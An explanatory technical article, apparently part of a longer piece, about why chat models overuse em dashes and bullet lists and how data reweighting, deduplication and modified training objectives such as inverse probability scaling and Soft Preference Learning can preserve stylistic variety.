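For a long time, ChatGPT kept using em dashes after users told it to stop, as Engadget's *OpenAI says ChatGPT will listen* recalls. In November 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that the chatbot now obeyed if users put the request in their custom instructions, a setting for standing preferences. OpenAI's post, quoted in heise's *Sam Altman*, said only that ChatGPT was "better" at avoiding them. Gizmodo's *ChatGPT Achieves a New Level of Intelligence* points out that the default had not changed and that some users still got em dashes despite the instruction.

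Em dashes were therefore a learned requirement for ChatGPT, at least before the change. They may have persisted because the default was too strong for the instruction to overcome, or because training gave custom instructions too little influence, so their persistence doesn't show that a reward model scored a sentence with a dash higher than the same sentence with a comma.

Freeburg's measurements suggest that how strong a model's default is and how well it follows instructions can vary separately. Four models wrote essays with no restriction, with a ban on markdown, and with a ban on both markdown and em dashes. The table gives the number of em dashes per 1,000 words.

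| Model | No restriction | No markdown | No markdown or em dashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 11.5 | 8.2 | 3.9 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 8.7 | 4.8 | 1.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.5 | 0.2 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |

DeepSeek and Claude initially used em dashes at almost the same rate, but only Claude stopped when told to. Even under an explicit ban, GPT-4.1 used slightly more em dashes than the average of 3.2 in a sample of eight published human essays.

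A ban on em dashes may also be harder to follow than a ban on lists. A single decision to write in paragraphs settles most of the formatting, but the model has to avoid a dash at every place where one would fit. If an essay has 60 such places, the model must keep the chance of using a dash below about 0.09% at each one to leave out dashes entirely in 95% of essays.

Nobody outside OpenAI has established where the em dash habit came from. According to 99% Invisible's *The Em Dash*, Altman told a podcast host that his team added more em dashes because users liked them, and that there were now too many. This suggests that user preferences played a part, but it doesn't show which stage of training was responsible or how common the dashes were beforehand.

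In *Why do AI models use so many em-dashes?*, Goedecke suspects that developers scanned many books from the late 1800s and early 1900s, which used about 30% more em dashes than modern English. He calls this largely speculation. It also leaves most of the increase unexplained, since copying those books exactly would raise the rate by only about 30%, and he says GPT-4o uses about ten times as many em dashes as GPT-3.5.

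Freeburg proposes instead that models learn from markdown to mark boundaries with dashes, and that later training strengthens or weakens this tendency. The only direct comparison supports this only weakly. The pretrained version of Llama 3.1 8B produced four em dashes in 8,186 words, and the instruction-tuned version produced none. Freeburg acknowledges that the theory is hard to test because it can explain both high and low rates.

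### Scoring pairs that differ only in style

If a judge scores the minority style lower when nothing else differs, that is direct evidence of a learned requirement. Some reward models did this to prose in the matched-pair tests described earlier. The company could learn more from its own test by scoring each pair under three prompts: the plain question, the question with a request for a list, and the question with a request for prose. If the list scores higher only under the first two, the reward model's preference for lists is a default that a request can override. If the list also scores higher under the third, the reward model treats lists as required even when the user asks for prose.

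AI judges may prefer different formats for different tasks. In *Judging the Judges*, Claude and one other judge chose the markdown version of every answer about mathematics or reasoning. For creative writing, Claude had no overall preference between markdown and prose, and GPT-4o favoured prose. Each of these results rests on only ten questions, judged in both orders. Still, a judge that stops preferring markdown when it grades creative writing has not learned that every good answer needs markdown.

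Style can also affect scores for qualities that should not depend on it. *Style Wins, Substance Loses* (2026) had AI judges grade research ideas presented in different styles. Clarity scores changed most, followed by feasibility scores. Rewording an idea can make it clearer, but it doesn't make the experiment more feasible.

Familiarity is one possible reason for such preferences. Researchers measure it with perplexity, which is low when a model can easily predict a text. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) found that AI judges rated low-perplexity text more highly than human evaluators did, whether or not the judge had written it. A judge with this tendency would penalise a rare style even if no one had specified a preferred style.

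Later studies suggest that familiarity explains only part of the judges' behaviour. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) had judges compare answers in different languages and found a correlation of only about −0.3 to −0.4 between preference and the difference in log perplexity. At the same difference in perplexity, the judge was more likely to choose an English answer over a Chinese one than over another English one.

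*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) compared how judges treated their own and other models' answers at similar levels of perplexity. It used a ratio where anything above 1 means that judges favour their own answers. For the most predictable quarter of answers, the ratio was still 1.48 for programming, but it was 1.03 for health questions, close to no bias.

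A judge may also favour familiar answers because they are better. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) used three other AI models as a reference for quality to separate bias from merit, and found that response style still influenced the bias. However, the reference models might share the judge's preferences, so human readers would be a more independent check.

An unusual answer can also score low for reasons other than its style. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) took 72 student mathematics solutions that AI judges had badly misgraded and rewrote them in a standard format without changing the reasoning. The judges still made large errors on 88.9% of them. They mainly had difficulty with the students' reasoning, so a more familiar format hardly helped.

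### Trying tasks without demonstrations

The company's 100 answers all give everyday advice. To see how far the preference for lists has spread, the company could ask the chatbot for a letter of condolence, a bedtime story and a message to a landlord. If it writes these in prose, it has probably learned to use lists for advice. Bullet points in the condolence letter would suggest that it has learned a much broader rule.

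Researchers have to run the same test on the model from before fine-tuning, because it may already have used lists in these tasks. In Freeburg's essays, the pretrained Llama 3.1 8B used 28 markdown features and the instruction-tuned version used five. Someone looking only at the tuned model might have attributed its formatting to instruction tuning, which had reduced it.

The goblin habit described earlier spread to settings where nobody had rewarded it, but a habit can appear everywhere and still stop on request. The company should therefore ask for prose in the new tasks too, to see whether the model complies. Outsiders can't run this test properly on most commercial chatbots because they don't know which tasks the training data covered.

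### Describing the options, then sampling them

For the last test, the company could ask its chatbot what share of good answers to the sleep question would be lists, then ask the sleep question 200 times in separate conversations. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, made this comparison with choices that are easy to count. They gave GPT-4o a target, such as answering A 70% of the time and B 30%, and made 200 calls per target at a temperature of 1, asking for one answer in each call.

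When the target was an even spread over the numbers 1 to 5, one number made up 94.3% of the answers. On five uneven or two-peaked targets, a single option made up at least 98%. With the 70/30 target, GPT-4o always answered A. When the researchers swapped the percentages, it always answered B, so it was using the instruction, but only to select one answer.

For the 70/30 target, the top two logits differed by 14.75 nats (natural-logarithm units), which made A about 2.5 million times as likely as B. Without the instruction, the gap was only 6.5 nats, so asking for some B answers made them rarer. The gap exceeded 16 nats for one five-way target but was only 3.75 for a three-way one. Sampling A and B in a 70/30 ratio would require a temperature of about 17. The software allows at most 2, and at that temperature B would appear about once in 1,600 answers.

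GPT-4o did much better when it described the target in a single call, either as a list of 20 example answers or as probabilities, than when it gave one answer at a time. Jang and colleagues measured errors by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. If 80% of answers should be lists, a model that writes only lists has a distance of 0.2. The average distance was 0.03 for both kinds of description and 0.43 to 0.52 for eight ways of asking for one answer at a time.

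In those tests the prompt stated the target, so an accurate description needed little knowledge. A second experiment used 100 questions from American opinion surveys, and the model had to supply the percentages itself. Its descriptions had an average distance of 0.22 from the real results. When it was asked to answer as 100 different people, one call each, the distance was 0.46. In a smaller set of repeated calls, 57% of the person-question pairs produced the same answer all 50 times.

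Pretrained models were less concentrated, though not reliable. Instruction tuning raised the average distance from the target, across five targets, from 0.19 to 0.34 for Llama 3.1 8B, from 0.20 to 0.45 for Mistral 7B, and from 0.20 to 0.54 for Qwen2.5 7B. Mistral's public description mentions supervised fine-tuning but no RLHF, so preference training doesn't seem to be necessary for the effect. Llama's one exception was the 70/30 target, where the tuned model came closer than the pretrained one.

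Only the pretrained models had been given worked examples, three in each prompt, which could have affected the comparison. So Jang and colleagues ran another test with identical prompts, adding instruction tuning's changes to the pretrained weights a quarter at a time. For Qwen2.5, the distance rose steadily from 0.20 with none of the changes to 0.46 with all of them, and reached 0.52 when the changes were made a quarter larger than in the tuned model. This is good evidence that the tuning caused most of the increase, but it doesn't identify which examples or rewards were responsible.

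A model can describe a distribution correctly and still sample from it incorrectly. "70% A and 30% B" is a single correct reply, so a model that always chooses its most likely words can produce it. Jang and colleagues collected the probability descriptions at temperature zero. To sample correctly, the model has to give A a probability of 0.7 when it answers. Rewarding single answers doesn't teach this, because repeating the best answer every time gets the highest reward.

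Separate calls also share no memory, so the model can't adjust for having already answered A 199 times. When it writes 20 examples in one reply, the earlier ones are in its context and it can balance them. The order of the examples was almost the same in every reply, which indicates that GPT-4o was constructing a suitable mixture rather than drawing at random. When the researchers asked for a "list" of only one example, the failure returned.

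Telling the model to draw a random number first didn't solve the problem. For the 70/30 target, GPT-4o was supposed to pick a number between 0 and 1 and answer A if it was below 0.7. All its numbers fell between 0.23 and 0.65, so the answer was always A.

Results for newer models varied widely. When asked for a random number from 1 to 100, GPT-5.4 gave its most common answer, 73, in 11% of calls, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 47 every time. Both models could describe the five targets almost perfectly.

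Telling GPT-4o not to give its most common answer worked, but it didn't restore variety. The model normally chose 42 in 78% of calls. When told not to choose 42, it never did, but it chose 37 in 52% of calls. Similarly, a chatbot that writes prose on request may still give a list to everyone who asks without specifying a format.

Jang and colleagues tested short answers and left long ones to future work, so the size of the gap for lists and prose is unknown. The accuracy of a description also depends on the model that produces it. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, Huang, Diggans and colleagues (2026) prompted nine open models to estimate how likely travellers were to choose each of 300 airports. Each model's top choices soon stabilised over repeated requests, but different models gave very different distributions, even within the Llama family. If the company's chatbot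 consistently estimates that half of all good answers would be prose, this shows that it includes prose among the options, but the company would have to ask readers whether they find prose equally good.

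## Reweighting and deduplicating the training data

If tests like these show that the chatbot keeps using lists, the company can change how much each of its 100 answers counts. Reweighting multiplies an example's contribution to the training loss by a chosen number. Deduplication deletes repeated examples, which amounts to giving the extra copies a weight of zero.

### Inverse-frequency weights

The simplest scheme gives every style the same total weight. With two styles and 100 answers, each style should add up to 50, so each of the 80 lists gets a weight of 50/80 = 0.625 and each of the 20 prose answers gets 50/20 = 2.5. If the model writes lists with probability q, the average loss becomes

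−0.5 log q − 0.5 log(1 − q)

and its minimum moves from 80% lists to 50%.

The company still has only twenty examples of prose, though, and each now has four times the influence of a list. Statisticians express the cost as an effective sample size, which is the square of the total weight divided by the sum of the squared weights:

100² / (80 × 0.625² + 20 × 2.5²) = 10,000/156.25 = 64

An average over the weighted file is about as noisy as an average over 64 equally weighted answers. The effective sample shrinks much further when the minority is small. Balancing a 98/2 file reduces it to about eight answers, and any quirk of the two prose answers then strongly influences how the model writes prose.

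The company can aim for any share t of lists by weighting each list by t/0.8 and each prose answer by (1 − t)/0.2.

| Target share of lists | Weight of each list | Weight of each prose answer | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1 | 1 | 100 |
| 70% | 0.875 | 1.5 | 94 |
| 60% | 0.75 | 2 | 80 |
| 50% | 0.625 | 2.5 | 64 |
| 20% | 0.25 | 4 | 31 |

The file gives no basis for weighting one row more than another. Even a 50/50 target depends on how someone has sorted the answers into styles. If the company counts the four kinds of list from the earlier example as separate styles, there are five styles with twenty answers each. Inverse-frequency weighting then gives every answer a weight of 1, and the model still writes lists 80% of the time.

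A survey of readers wouldn't settle how to balance the formats, because the answer also depends on what the company wants. Suppose 70% of readers prefer lists and the chatbot can't tell who is asking. If it always writes lists, 70% of readers get the format they prefer. If it writes lists at random 70% of the time, 58% do (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), and with a 50/50 split, half do. A company that wants to please as many readers as possible on each question therefore shouldn't balance the formats. Balancing makes more sense if it wants variety for its own sake, or wants to keep prose from becoming so rare that later training eliminates it.

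Later training can also undo the balance. As calculated earlier, if 60% of raters prefer lists and β is 0.1, the best policy writes lists about 98% of the time even when training starts from a balanced model. Reweighting the demonstrations matters much more if raters like both formats equally.

### Letting training set the weights

Balancing has a clearer aim when behaviours belong to different situations. Parekh and colleagues compared several ways of choosing the weights for their simulated robot arm. With equal weights for k behaviours, the loss on any one of them is at most k times the total. With two behaviours and a total loss of 0.1, neither can have a loss above 0.2, whereas ordinary training would allow up to 0.5 for a behaviour that makes up 20% of the data.

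But equal weights don't guarantee equal skill. Parekh and colleagues give the example of a robot that must drop a ball into a large bin and throw another at a moving target. Throwing is harder to learn and leaves less room for error, so it may need more than half the weight.

Their alternative adjusts the weights during training according to each behaviour's excess loss:

excess loss = current loss − reference loss

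The reference loss is the accuracy the developer is aiming for. Training alternates between two steps. It raises the weights of behaviours with a large excess loss, then updates the policy under the new weights, until every behaviour has the same excess. The outcome depends on the reference, and the researchers compared three:

- Zero, which asks for the same loss on every behaviour.
- The loss of a policy trained on the original, unbalanced data, which an earlier method called Re-Mix uses.
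- The lowest loss the policy can reach on each behaviour with the best possible mix of the whole dataset, which is their own proposal.

To find that lowest loss, their method updates the policy under the current weights, measures the new policy's loss on one behaviour, and changes the weights in the direction that would have lowered that loss. They call this a meta-gradient because it passes the gradient back through the policy's update. The best mix for one behaviour can include examples of others. For instance, demonstrations of lifting a block on the left also teach the robot something about lifting one in the middle.

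Re-Mix worked well when all the demonstrations were good. With 10 demonstrations of moving the slider and 20 of opening the drawer, it raised the robot's success on the slider above the level reached with 15 of each, but success on the drawer fell.

Re-Mix failed when some demonstrations were poor. With 100 good demonstrations of lifting a block and 50 poor ones, it lowered success at all three block positions. In a similar test with 60 good and 30 poor demonstrations, the methods settled on these weights:

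| Method | Total weight of poor demonstrations | Total weight of good demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Original data | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Zero reference | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Re-Mix | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| Meta-gradient | 0.06 | 0.94 |

Re-Mix's reference loss was 0.52 for the poor demonstrations and 0.93 for the good ones, so it required more accurate copying of the poor ones. The meta-gradient method set the references at 1.89 for the poor demonstrations and 1.51 for the good ones, and gave the poor ones almost no weight. It outperformed the zero reference at all three block positions and Re-Mix at two of them. For the drawer and slider, the differences between methods were not statistically significant (p = 0.18). Parekh and colleagues also report that a small imitation error doesn't always mean success at the task, and that hand-picked weights still did somewhat better than learned ones.

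These methods help less with lists and prose, because they set the split without any information about what readers need. If the format is a single choice and q is the model's probability of choosing a list, the loss is −log q for lists and −log(1 − q) for prose. With a zero reference, the two losses are equal at 50% lists. Re-Mix takes its reference from a model that has already learned the 80/20 split, so the excess losses are equal at 80% lists and the split doesn't change. The meta-gradient method takes its references from models trained on only one format. Each model predicts its own format perfectly, so both references are zero and the result is again 50%.

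### When the minority is wrong

The poor demonstrations made up a third of the robot's data, and the best method gave them almost no weight. Inverse-frequency weighting would have raised their influence to half. The main objection to boosting minority behaviours automatically is that a behaviour may be rare because it is a mistake.

*When Preferences Diverge* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) applies this reasoning to preference data for image generators. It distinguishes minority labels that are errors, as when a rater picked the worse of two pictures of the *Titanic* sinking into a glass of water, from those that reflect valid but unusual tastes. The researchers showed 25 people two pictures of a girl who used to be a cat, and 18 preferred the one that the dataset recorded as the loser.

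To measure the harm, Zhang and colleagues swapped the winner and loser in some of the comparisons and trained Stable Diffusion 1.5, an open image generator, with a version of DPO. On ImageReward, an automatic score that predicts human ratings, the model scored −0.15 before this training and 0.16 after training on the original labels. Swapping 20% of the labels lowered the score after training to 0.00, which removed about half of the gain.

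Their remedy, Adaptive-DPO, estimates how likely each label is to belong to a minority. It compares several snapshots of the model during training and multiplies two quantities: how strongly the snapshots disagree with the label, and how much their judgements vary. The higher the product u, the less the comparison counts:

weight = 1/(1 + k·u)

The researchers set k to 10 for Stable Diffusion 1.5, so a comparison with u = 0.1 counts half as much as one with u = 0. The method also pushes the model to be more confident about labels that seem to belong to the majority. With 20% of the labels swapped, the method scored 0.34 and ordinary DPO scored 0.00. With the original labels, the scores were 0.43 and 0.16.

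This is good evidence that the method resists errors, because a swapped label contradicts what the rater chose, but much weaker evidence that unusual tastes do harm. ImageReward and the study's other measures predict what people in general will like, so a model can score higher by no longer matching a minority taste. If 20 of 100 raters prefer prose and the method halves the weight of their votes, the effective split becomes 80 to 10, and the fitted reward gap in favor of the majority's preference rises from 1.39 to 2.08.

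The same 20% of votes could therefore get a weight of 2.5 from one method and 0.5 from another. The company needs to know why the raters disagreed before it can choose between them. To find out, it could show some raters the same pair again a week later. Someone who misread an answer will often change their vote, while someone who dislikes lists probably won't.

Rare examples can also do harm even when they are correct. Meng, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Tuning Language Models for Robust Prediction of Diverse User Behaviors*, trained models to predict a phone user's next action from the previous twenty. Of the 37 possible behaviours, the most common, watching short videos, made up 43.6% of the data, and the 16 with shares above 1% together made up more than 97%.

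When Meng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on all the data, it predicted the rare behaviours correctly 29% of the time. When they left the rare behaviours out, accuracy on them rose to 39%. This is surprising because the prediction loss never rewards the model for predicting a rare behaviour, such as a taxi ride, that isn't in the dataset. The researchers suggest that the model learned the general pattern of people's days from the common behaviours and filled in the rest with knowledge from pretraining. They think fine-tuning on all the data biased it towards the most frequent behaviours.

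They then added a second stage that used a small, balanced set of cases the model had got wrong, covering all 37 behaviours. About twenty examples of each behaviour were enough. The finished model scored 39% on the rare behaviours, compared with 32% for GPT-4o without fine-tuning. Starting with all the data instead of only the common behaviours made the result about 11% worse on rare ones, so the order of training mattered as well as the balance.

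The company shouldn't expect to protect prose by deleting the twenty prose answers. In the phone study, each test case had a single recorded outcome, which the model could predict from the user's history. The sleep question contains no such clue about format. A model trained only on lists minimizes its loss by never writing prose for questions of this kind, although a short training run might leave some of its earlier habits intact. The company could more easily borrow the idea of a small balanced stage at the end of training.

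### Reweighting rewards

Reinforcement learning has no fixed file, so developers have to reweight the rewards instead. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* proposes inverse probability scaling to remove the advantage that frequency gives the commoner of two equally good answers. Added to GRPO, the method has four steps:

1. Sample a group of answers to a prompt.
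2. Calculate the share of the group that each outcome makes up.
3. Divide each answer's reward by the share of its outcome, or by a fixed minimum if the share is smaller than that.
4. Carry out the usual GRPO update with the new rewards.

Suppose a group contains eight lists and two prose answers, all correct. Without scaling, every answer gets 1 point, which is also the average, so the model doesn't change. Scaling divides each answer's reward by its style's share of the group, so each list gets 1/0.8 = 1.25 points and each prose answer gets 1/0.2 = 5. The average is now 2, so training makes prose more likely and lists less likely. Once the group contains five of each, every answer gets 2 points and training no longer favors either style.

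The scaling also reverses the drift in the earlier example with correct lists, correct prose and wrong answers. The logit of an answer with reward r and probability p now changes at the rate r − p × (sum of the rewards for all possible answers).

| Answer | Share | Change in logit, ordinary | Change in logit, scaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct list | 40% | +0.20 | +0.20 |
| Correct prose | 10% | +0.05 | +0.80 |
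| Wrong | 50% | −0.25 | −1.00 |

The share of prose answers now rises until they are as common as lists and the wrong answers have disappeared. In general, each answer's share ends up proportional to its reward, so an answer that scores half a point is still half as common as one that scores a full point. A company may want mediocre answers to be rarer than that.

Sinha and colleagues tested the method on HypoSpace, a set of problems that each have many valid solutions, all of them known. One task is to find every causal diagram that fits a set of experiments. The table shows the percentage of valid solutions that each trained model found.

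| Task | GRPO | GRPO with inverse probability scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Causal diagrams | 16.0% | 43.9% |
| Three-dimensional structures | 31.6% | 90.0% |
| Logical rules for genetics | 9.5% | 60.7% |

The results depended on the group size and the minimum share. On the causal task, groups of four answers produced only 17.6%. The best result came from groups of 16 with a minimum share of 0.2, but groups of 32 with the same minimum reached only 25.6%. A small group gives a rough estimate of each outcome's share, while a large group can contain very rare outcomes whose rewards become very large if the minimum is low.

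In a separate test on designing drug-like molecules, the method replaced the learning rule of an established system called REINVENT. The modified system found 7,371 distinct molecules above a quality threshold, compared with 5,695 for the original. With a stricter threshold, it found 1,580, compared with 418 for the original.

Someone still has to decide which answers count as the same outcome. If the chatbot writes eight differently worded answers and each counts as a separate outcome, every share is one-eighth. The method then multiplies every reward by eight, and GRPO's normalisation cancels the change. If the four kinds of list count as separate outcomes, each has the same target share as prose, so lists make up 80% of the correct answers. If all correct answers count as one outcome, the method doesn't protect prose.

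Differences that the method doesn't count can still be lost. In the grid experiment mentioned earlier, the policy trained with scaling went to both destinations about equally often, but it still settled on a few of the paths to each. A model could likewise keep several correct answers to a problem while writing all of them in one style.

Personalised rewards need a different kind of label. *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (Wang, Peters and colleagues, 2026) points out that some users' preferences are harder to satisfy than others'. Its method therefore judges each answer against all the rewards recorded so far in training for users with similar preferences, instead of against the other answers in its group.

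Suppose answers for readers who like prose have averaged 0.3 points, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The model now writes a group of answers that average 0.4, with a standard deviation of 0.05, and one of them scores 0.35. GRPO gives that answer an advantage of (0.35 − 0.4)/0.05 = −1 and makes it less likely. The personalised method gives it (0.35 − 0.3)/0.1 = +0.5 and makes it more likely, because it scored above these readers' past average.

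Wang and colleagues tested this on film recommendations, after sorting users into groups by their profiles. In one comparison, Qwen3-8B picked the next film a user watched in 75.7% of cases, up from 71.9% with GRPO. The gap between the best-served and worst-served groups narrowed only slightly, from 12.5 to 11.3 points. In another test with four films to choose from, accuracy rose from 63.8% to 65.8%.

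A task closer to the choice between lists and prose used seven invented reviewers, each with a favourite kind of music and a distinct writing style. Similarity in meaning to the reference reviews rose from 0.58 to 0.62 for Qwen3-8B and from 0.709 to 0.715 for a smaller model. These gains are modest, and the measure doesn't isolate style.

The improvement in film recommendations depended on the group labels, and it disappeared when the researchers assigned users to groups at random. The method also needs information about the user in the prompt. It could teach the company's chatbot to write prose for people known to like prose, but it gives no guidance on what to write when the prompt contains nothing about the user.

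### Counting each copy once

Deduplication doesn't require style labels, so it is easy to apply to billions of documents. If an answer appears c times, keeping one copy has the same effect on the loss as weighting each copy by 1/c. Methods differ in what they treat as a copy.

Exact deduplication computes a short code, called a hash, from each text and removes texts with the same code. It misses copies that differ by even a single comma. Near-duplicate methods measure how much two texts overlap, often with the Jaccard similarity, the number of elements they share divided by the number that appear in either. Semantic deduplication converts each text into a list of numbers representing its meaning and removes texts whose numbers are very close.

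Comparing every pair of documents on the web would take too long, so developers often use MinHash, a shortcut that Broder published in 1997. *FineWeb2* (2025), which describes a multilingual collection of web text, breaks each document into overlapping runs of five words. A hash function turns each run into a number, and MinHash keeps the smallest. The chance that two documents have the same smallest number equals their Jaccard similarity. *FineWeb2* uses 14 sets of eight such numbers and treats two documents as duplicates if all eight match in at least one set. For a similarity s, the probability of a match is therefore

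1 − (1 − s⁸)¹⁴

This gives about 5% for documents with a similarity of 0.5, 77% at 0.75 and 92% at 0.8.

Researchers first adopted these methods to make training more efficient and to stop models from memorising text, not to preserve variety of style. *A Survey on Large Language Models with some Insights on their Capabilities* (2025) credits Hernandez and colleagues (2022) with finding that repeated data can make training unstable and cause overfitting. Lee and colleagues published an influential paper on deduplication the same year. Semantic methods followed in 2023 with SemDeDup and D4, which *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026) cites as earlier work. Developers now combine exact and semantic deduplication. *MobileLLM-R2* (2026), for example, describes removing exact copies by hash, then removing texts whose meanings have a similarity of at least 0.92, where 1 is identical.

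Deduplication doesn't necessarily change which style is in the majority. Suppose 40 of the company's 80 lists are extra copies of one answer that also appears among the other 40. Removing the copies leaves 40 lists and 20 prose answers, which lowers the share of lists from 80% to 67%. The remaining lists are all different, so deduplication would not remove any of them.

*TuneAhead* (2026), a method for predicting how well fine-tuning will work, measures duplication as the fraction of all pairs that are near-copies. Before deduplication, one answer appears 41 times in the file, which makes 820 matching pairs out of 4,950, or about 17%. After deduplication, the fraction is zero, although lists still outnumber prose two to one.

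Deduplication can also make the imbalance worse. If ten of the twenty prose answers had been the duplicates instead, removing them would leave 80 lists and 10 prose answers, raising the share of lists from 80% to 89%.

Semantic deduplication carries a further risk. Because it compares meaning, it might discard either a list or a paragraph when both give the same advice. MinHash would normally keep both, since they share few runs of five words. Suppose the file consists of twenty pieces of advice, each written as four lists and one paragraph. Keeping one version of each at random leaves 16 lists and 4 paragraphs on average. The split is still 80/20, but the model no longer sees the same advice in both formats. The robot experiments suggested that recording several valid actions for the same situation can help a policy retain them.

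How often people copied a text may also indicate something about its quality. *FineWeb2* kept one document from each cluster of near-copies but recorded how many there had been. Models trained on the deduplicated text generally performed better, though the gain varied widely between languages. The developers then used the recorded counts to decide which documents to repeat, a step they call rehydration. This helped even in languages where deduplication had made little or no difference, so counting each text once does not always give the best performance.

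The same idea applies to preference data. In the earlier example, adding three near-identical tables to the comparisons moved prose ahead of lists, although 80% of raters preferred lists. Procaccia and colleagues propose a training objective that gives less weight to answers resembling others, and they prove that it is robust to near-copies. If the four tables together count as much as one, the average win rate of prose falls from 84% back to 60%, and lists lead again with 80%. The objective restores the raters' majority preference but does not weaken it.

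### Repeated questions and repeated answers

A developer can remove repeated questions, repeated answers or both from fine-tuning data. *OpenThoughts* (2025) tested these choices while building a dataset of worked solutions for reasoning models. It compared keeping duplicate questions, removing exact duplicates and removing near-duplicates, each with 1, 4 or 16 answers per question from a teacher model. Several combinations gave similar results for programming and science. The final recipe removed exact duplicates for mathematics and science and removed no duplicates for programming.

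These tests measured accuracy, not how the choices affected style. Sixteen answers from one teacher can differ in wording and reasoning but share the teacher's usual format, and removing repeated questions doesn't change that format. Karouzos and colleagues note that material from this project is in the fine-tuning data for Olmo 3, whose two-teacher version still lost most of its variety of meaning at that stage.

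Removing repeated answers could do more to balance styles if one style contains more repeats. Zhao and colleagues used a method called expert iteration on models they had pretrained on three formats for solving mathematics problems. The model wrote 64 solutions to each problem, and the researchers kept the correct ones, removed duplicates and fine-tuned the original model on what remained. The fine-tuned model wrote the solutions for the next round, but each round of training restarted from the original model.

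After three rounds of expert iteration, the small model trained on all three formats had moved only slightly towards the short Python programs that became dominant under PPO, and it was less accurate than the PPO version. In a related test, a model pretrained on eight passes over those programs solved 60% of the test problems after PPO but fewer than 45% after expert iteration.

Deduplication might have contributed to the slower shift. Suppose the 64 attempts at a problem include 40 correct programs, only 10 of them distinct, and 10 correct solutions in ordinary language, all distinct. Removing duplicates would change the split from 80/20 to 50/50. Zhao and colleagues instead suspect that restarting from the original model slowed the shift, because it keeps small changes from building up between rounds. They didn't run a version that kept the duplicates, so their results can't separate the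 two explanations.

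## Training objectives, style labels and prompts that preserve variety

Reweighting and deduplication change the data but not what later training rewards, so preference training can undo the balance. To keep more prose, the company could change the training objective, label each answer's style, or change only the prompt.

### Separating variety from the reference model

As explained earlier, the KL penalty rewards both variety and answers that the reference model finds likely, and β sets the strength of both. Slocum and colleagues give each part its own setting. Their method, Soft Preference Learning, maximises

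J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) + α × entropy of π + β Σ π(y) log π_ref(y)

When α equals β, this is ordinary RLHF. In general, if a share p of raters prefer lists and the reference model writes lists with probability q₀, the best policy's share of lists, q, satisfies

q/(1 − q) = [q₀/(1 − q₀)]^(β/α) × [p/(1 − p)]^(1/α)

The exponent on the raters' odds is now 1/α instead of 1/β. The table shows the share of lists for β = 0.1.

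| α | Even reference, 80% of raters prefer lists | 80/20 reference, 80% of raters prefer lists | 80/20 reference, raters evenly split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99.9999% | 99.99998% | 80% |
| 0.2 | 99.9% | 99.95% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 94% | 95% | 57% |
| 1 | 80% | 82% | 53% |

At α = 1, the model nearly matches the raters' preferences and retains little of the demonstrators' influence, as the last column shows. If raters like both formats equally, the original 80/20 split becomes 53/47, so a larger α preserves variety but not the proportions in the company's file.

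Raising α has the same effect on the best policy as sampling at a higher temperature, except that the temperature applies to whole answers. Ordinary temperature applies to one token at a time, which can change which answer is most likely. Suppose a model begins one answer 50% of the time and then continues it correctly 90% of the time, for a total probability of 45%. A second answer has an opening with a probability of 40% and only one possible continuation, and a third opening has the remaining 10%. At a token temperature of 2, the first answer falls to 32% and the second to 38%. Applying the same temperature to whole answers would bring their probabilities closer together but keep the first answer more likely.

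Slocum and colleagues tested their method on Mistral-7B-Instruct, an open chat model, using three measures of quality and three of variety. In all nine pairings of a quality measure with a variety measure, the method gave a better trade-off than DPO with a higher token temperature. In six, it also beat DPO with filters that remove unlikely tokens.

Quality still fell as α rose, but the answers never became mostly nonsense the way they did at high token temperatures. The best results came from α between β and 1. At the highest temperatures, variety kept growing when measured by the distance between the answers' numerical representations, but an AI judge rated their content as less varied.

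On hard problems from GSM8K, a school mathematics test, Soft Preference Learning beat standard DPO by 10% when each model had 128 attempts, and it matched DPO's 128-attempt result with only 84. It did worse than DPO with a single attempt, so the extra variety helps only if someone can check the answers and pick a correct one. A ratio of α to β of just 1.2 worked fairly well across the mathematics tests. With β = 0.1 and a reference model that favours neither option, the option preferred by 80% of raters would still make up 99.999% of answers at that ratio. Problem-solving can therefore improve usefully even when the model's answers are far from proportional to raters' preferences.

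The third test measured calibration. A well-calibrated model is right about 70% of the time when it is 70% confident. DPO worsened calibration on two sets of multiple-choice questions. Raising α reduced the error until the model was better calibrated than the one training started from. Setting α slightly above β also improved accuracy.

### Matching the raters exactly

Xiao and colleagues start from the result they want, which is a model whose probabilities match the preferences in the reward model, and work backwards to the objective. Suppose the trainer adds a term R(π(y)) to each answer's reward. At the best policy, moving a little probability from one answer to another brings no gain, so

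r(y) + R(π(y)) + π(y)R′(π(y))

has the same value for every answer. Matching the raters requires r(y) = log π(y) + constant. Substituting this gives a differential equation,

R(π) + πR′(π) = constant − log π

whose solution is R(π) = −log π, apart from terms that don't affect the best policy. The average of −log π is the entropy, so this objective, called preference matching, is Soft Preference Learning with α = 1 and β = 0. If 80% of raters prefer lists, the best policy writes lists 80% of the time, whatever the reference model did.

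Removing the reference model creates a problem, because meaningless strings of tokens far outnumber good answers. Suppose a good list has a reward of 10 and each of a million meaningless strings has a reward of 0. The list is about 22,000 times as likely as any one string, but together the strings are 45 times as likely as the list. Xiao and colleagues therefore restrict the objective to responses that resemble natural language, and used this version in the experiments described earlier.

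The restriction removes gibberish but not the fluent mistakes that some raters miss.

GX-Chen and colleagues instead aim to give every high-reward kind of answer the same probability, using a method called MARA. By the earlier formula, if the reference model writes lists 80% of the time and prose 20%, prose needs a reward bonus of β ln 4, or about 0.14 points at β = 0.1, to become as common as equally good lists. They report that MARA improved variety and performance in language models and in models that generate molecules. It worked with either direction of the KL penalty, while both directions failed without it.

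### Training on rare good answers and common poor ones

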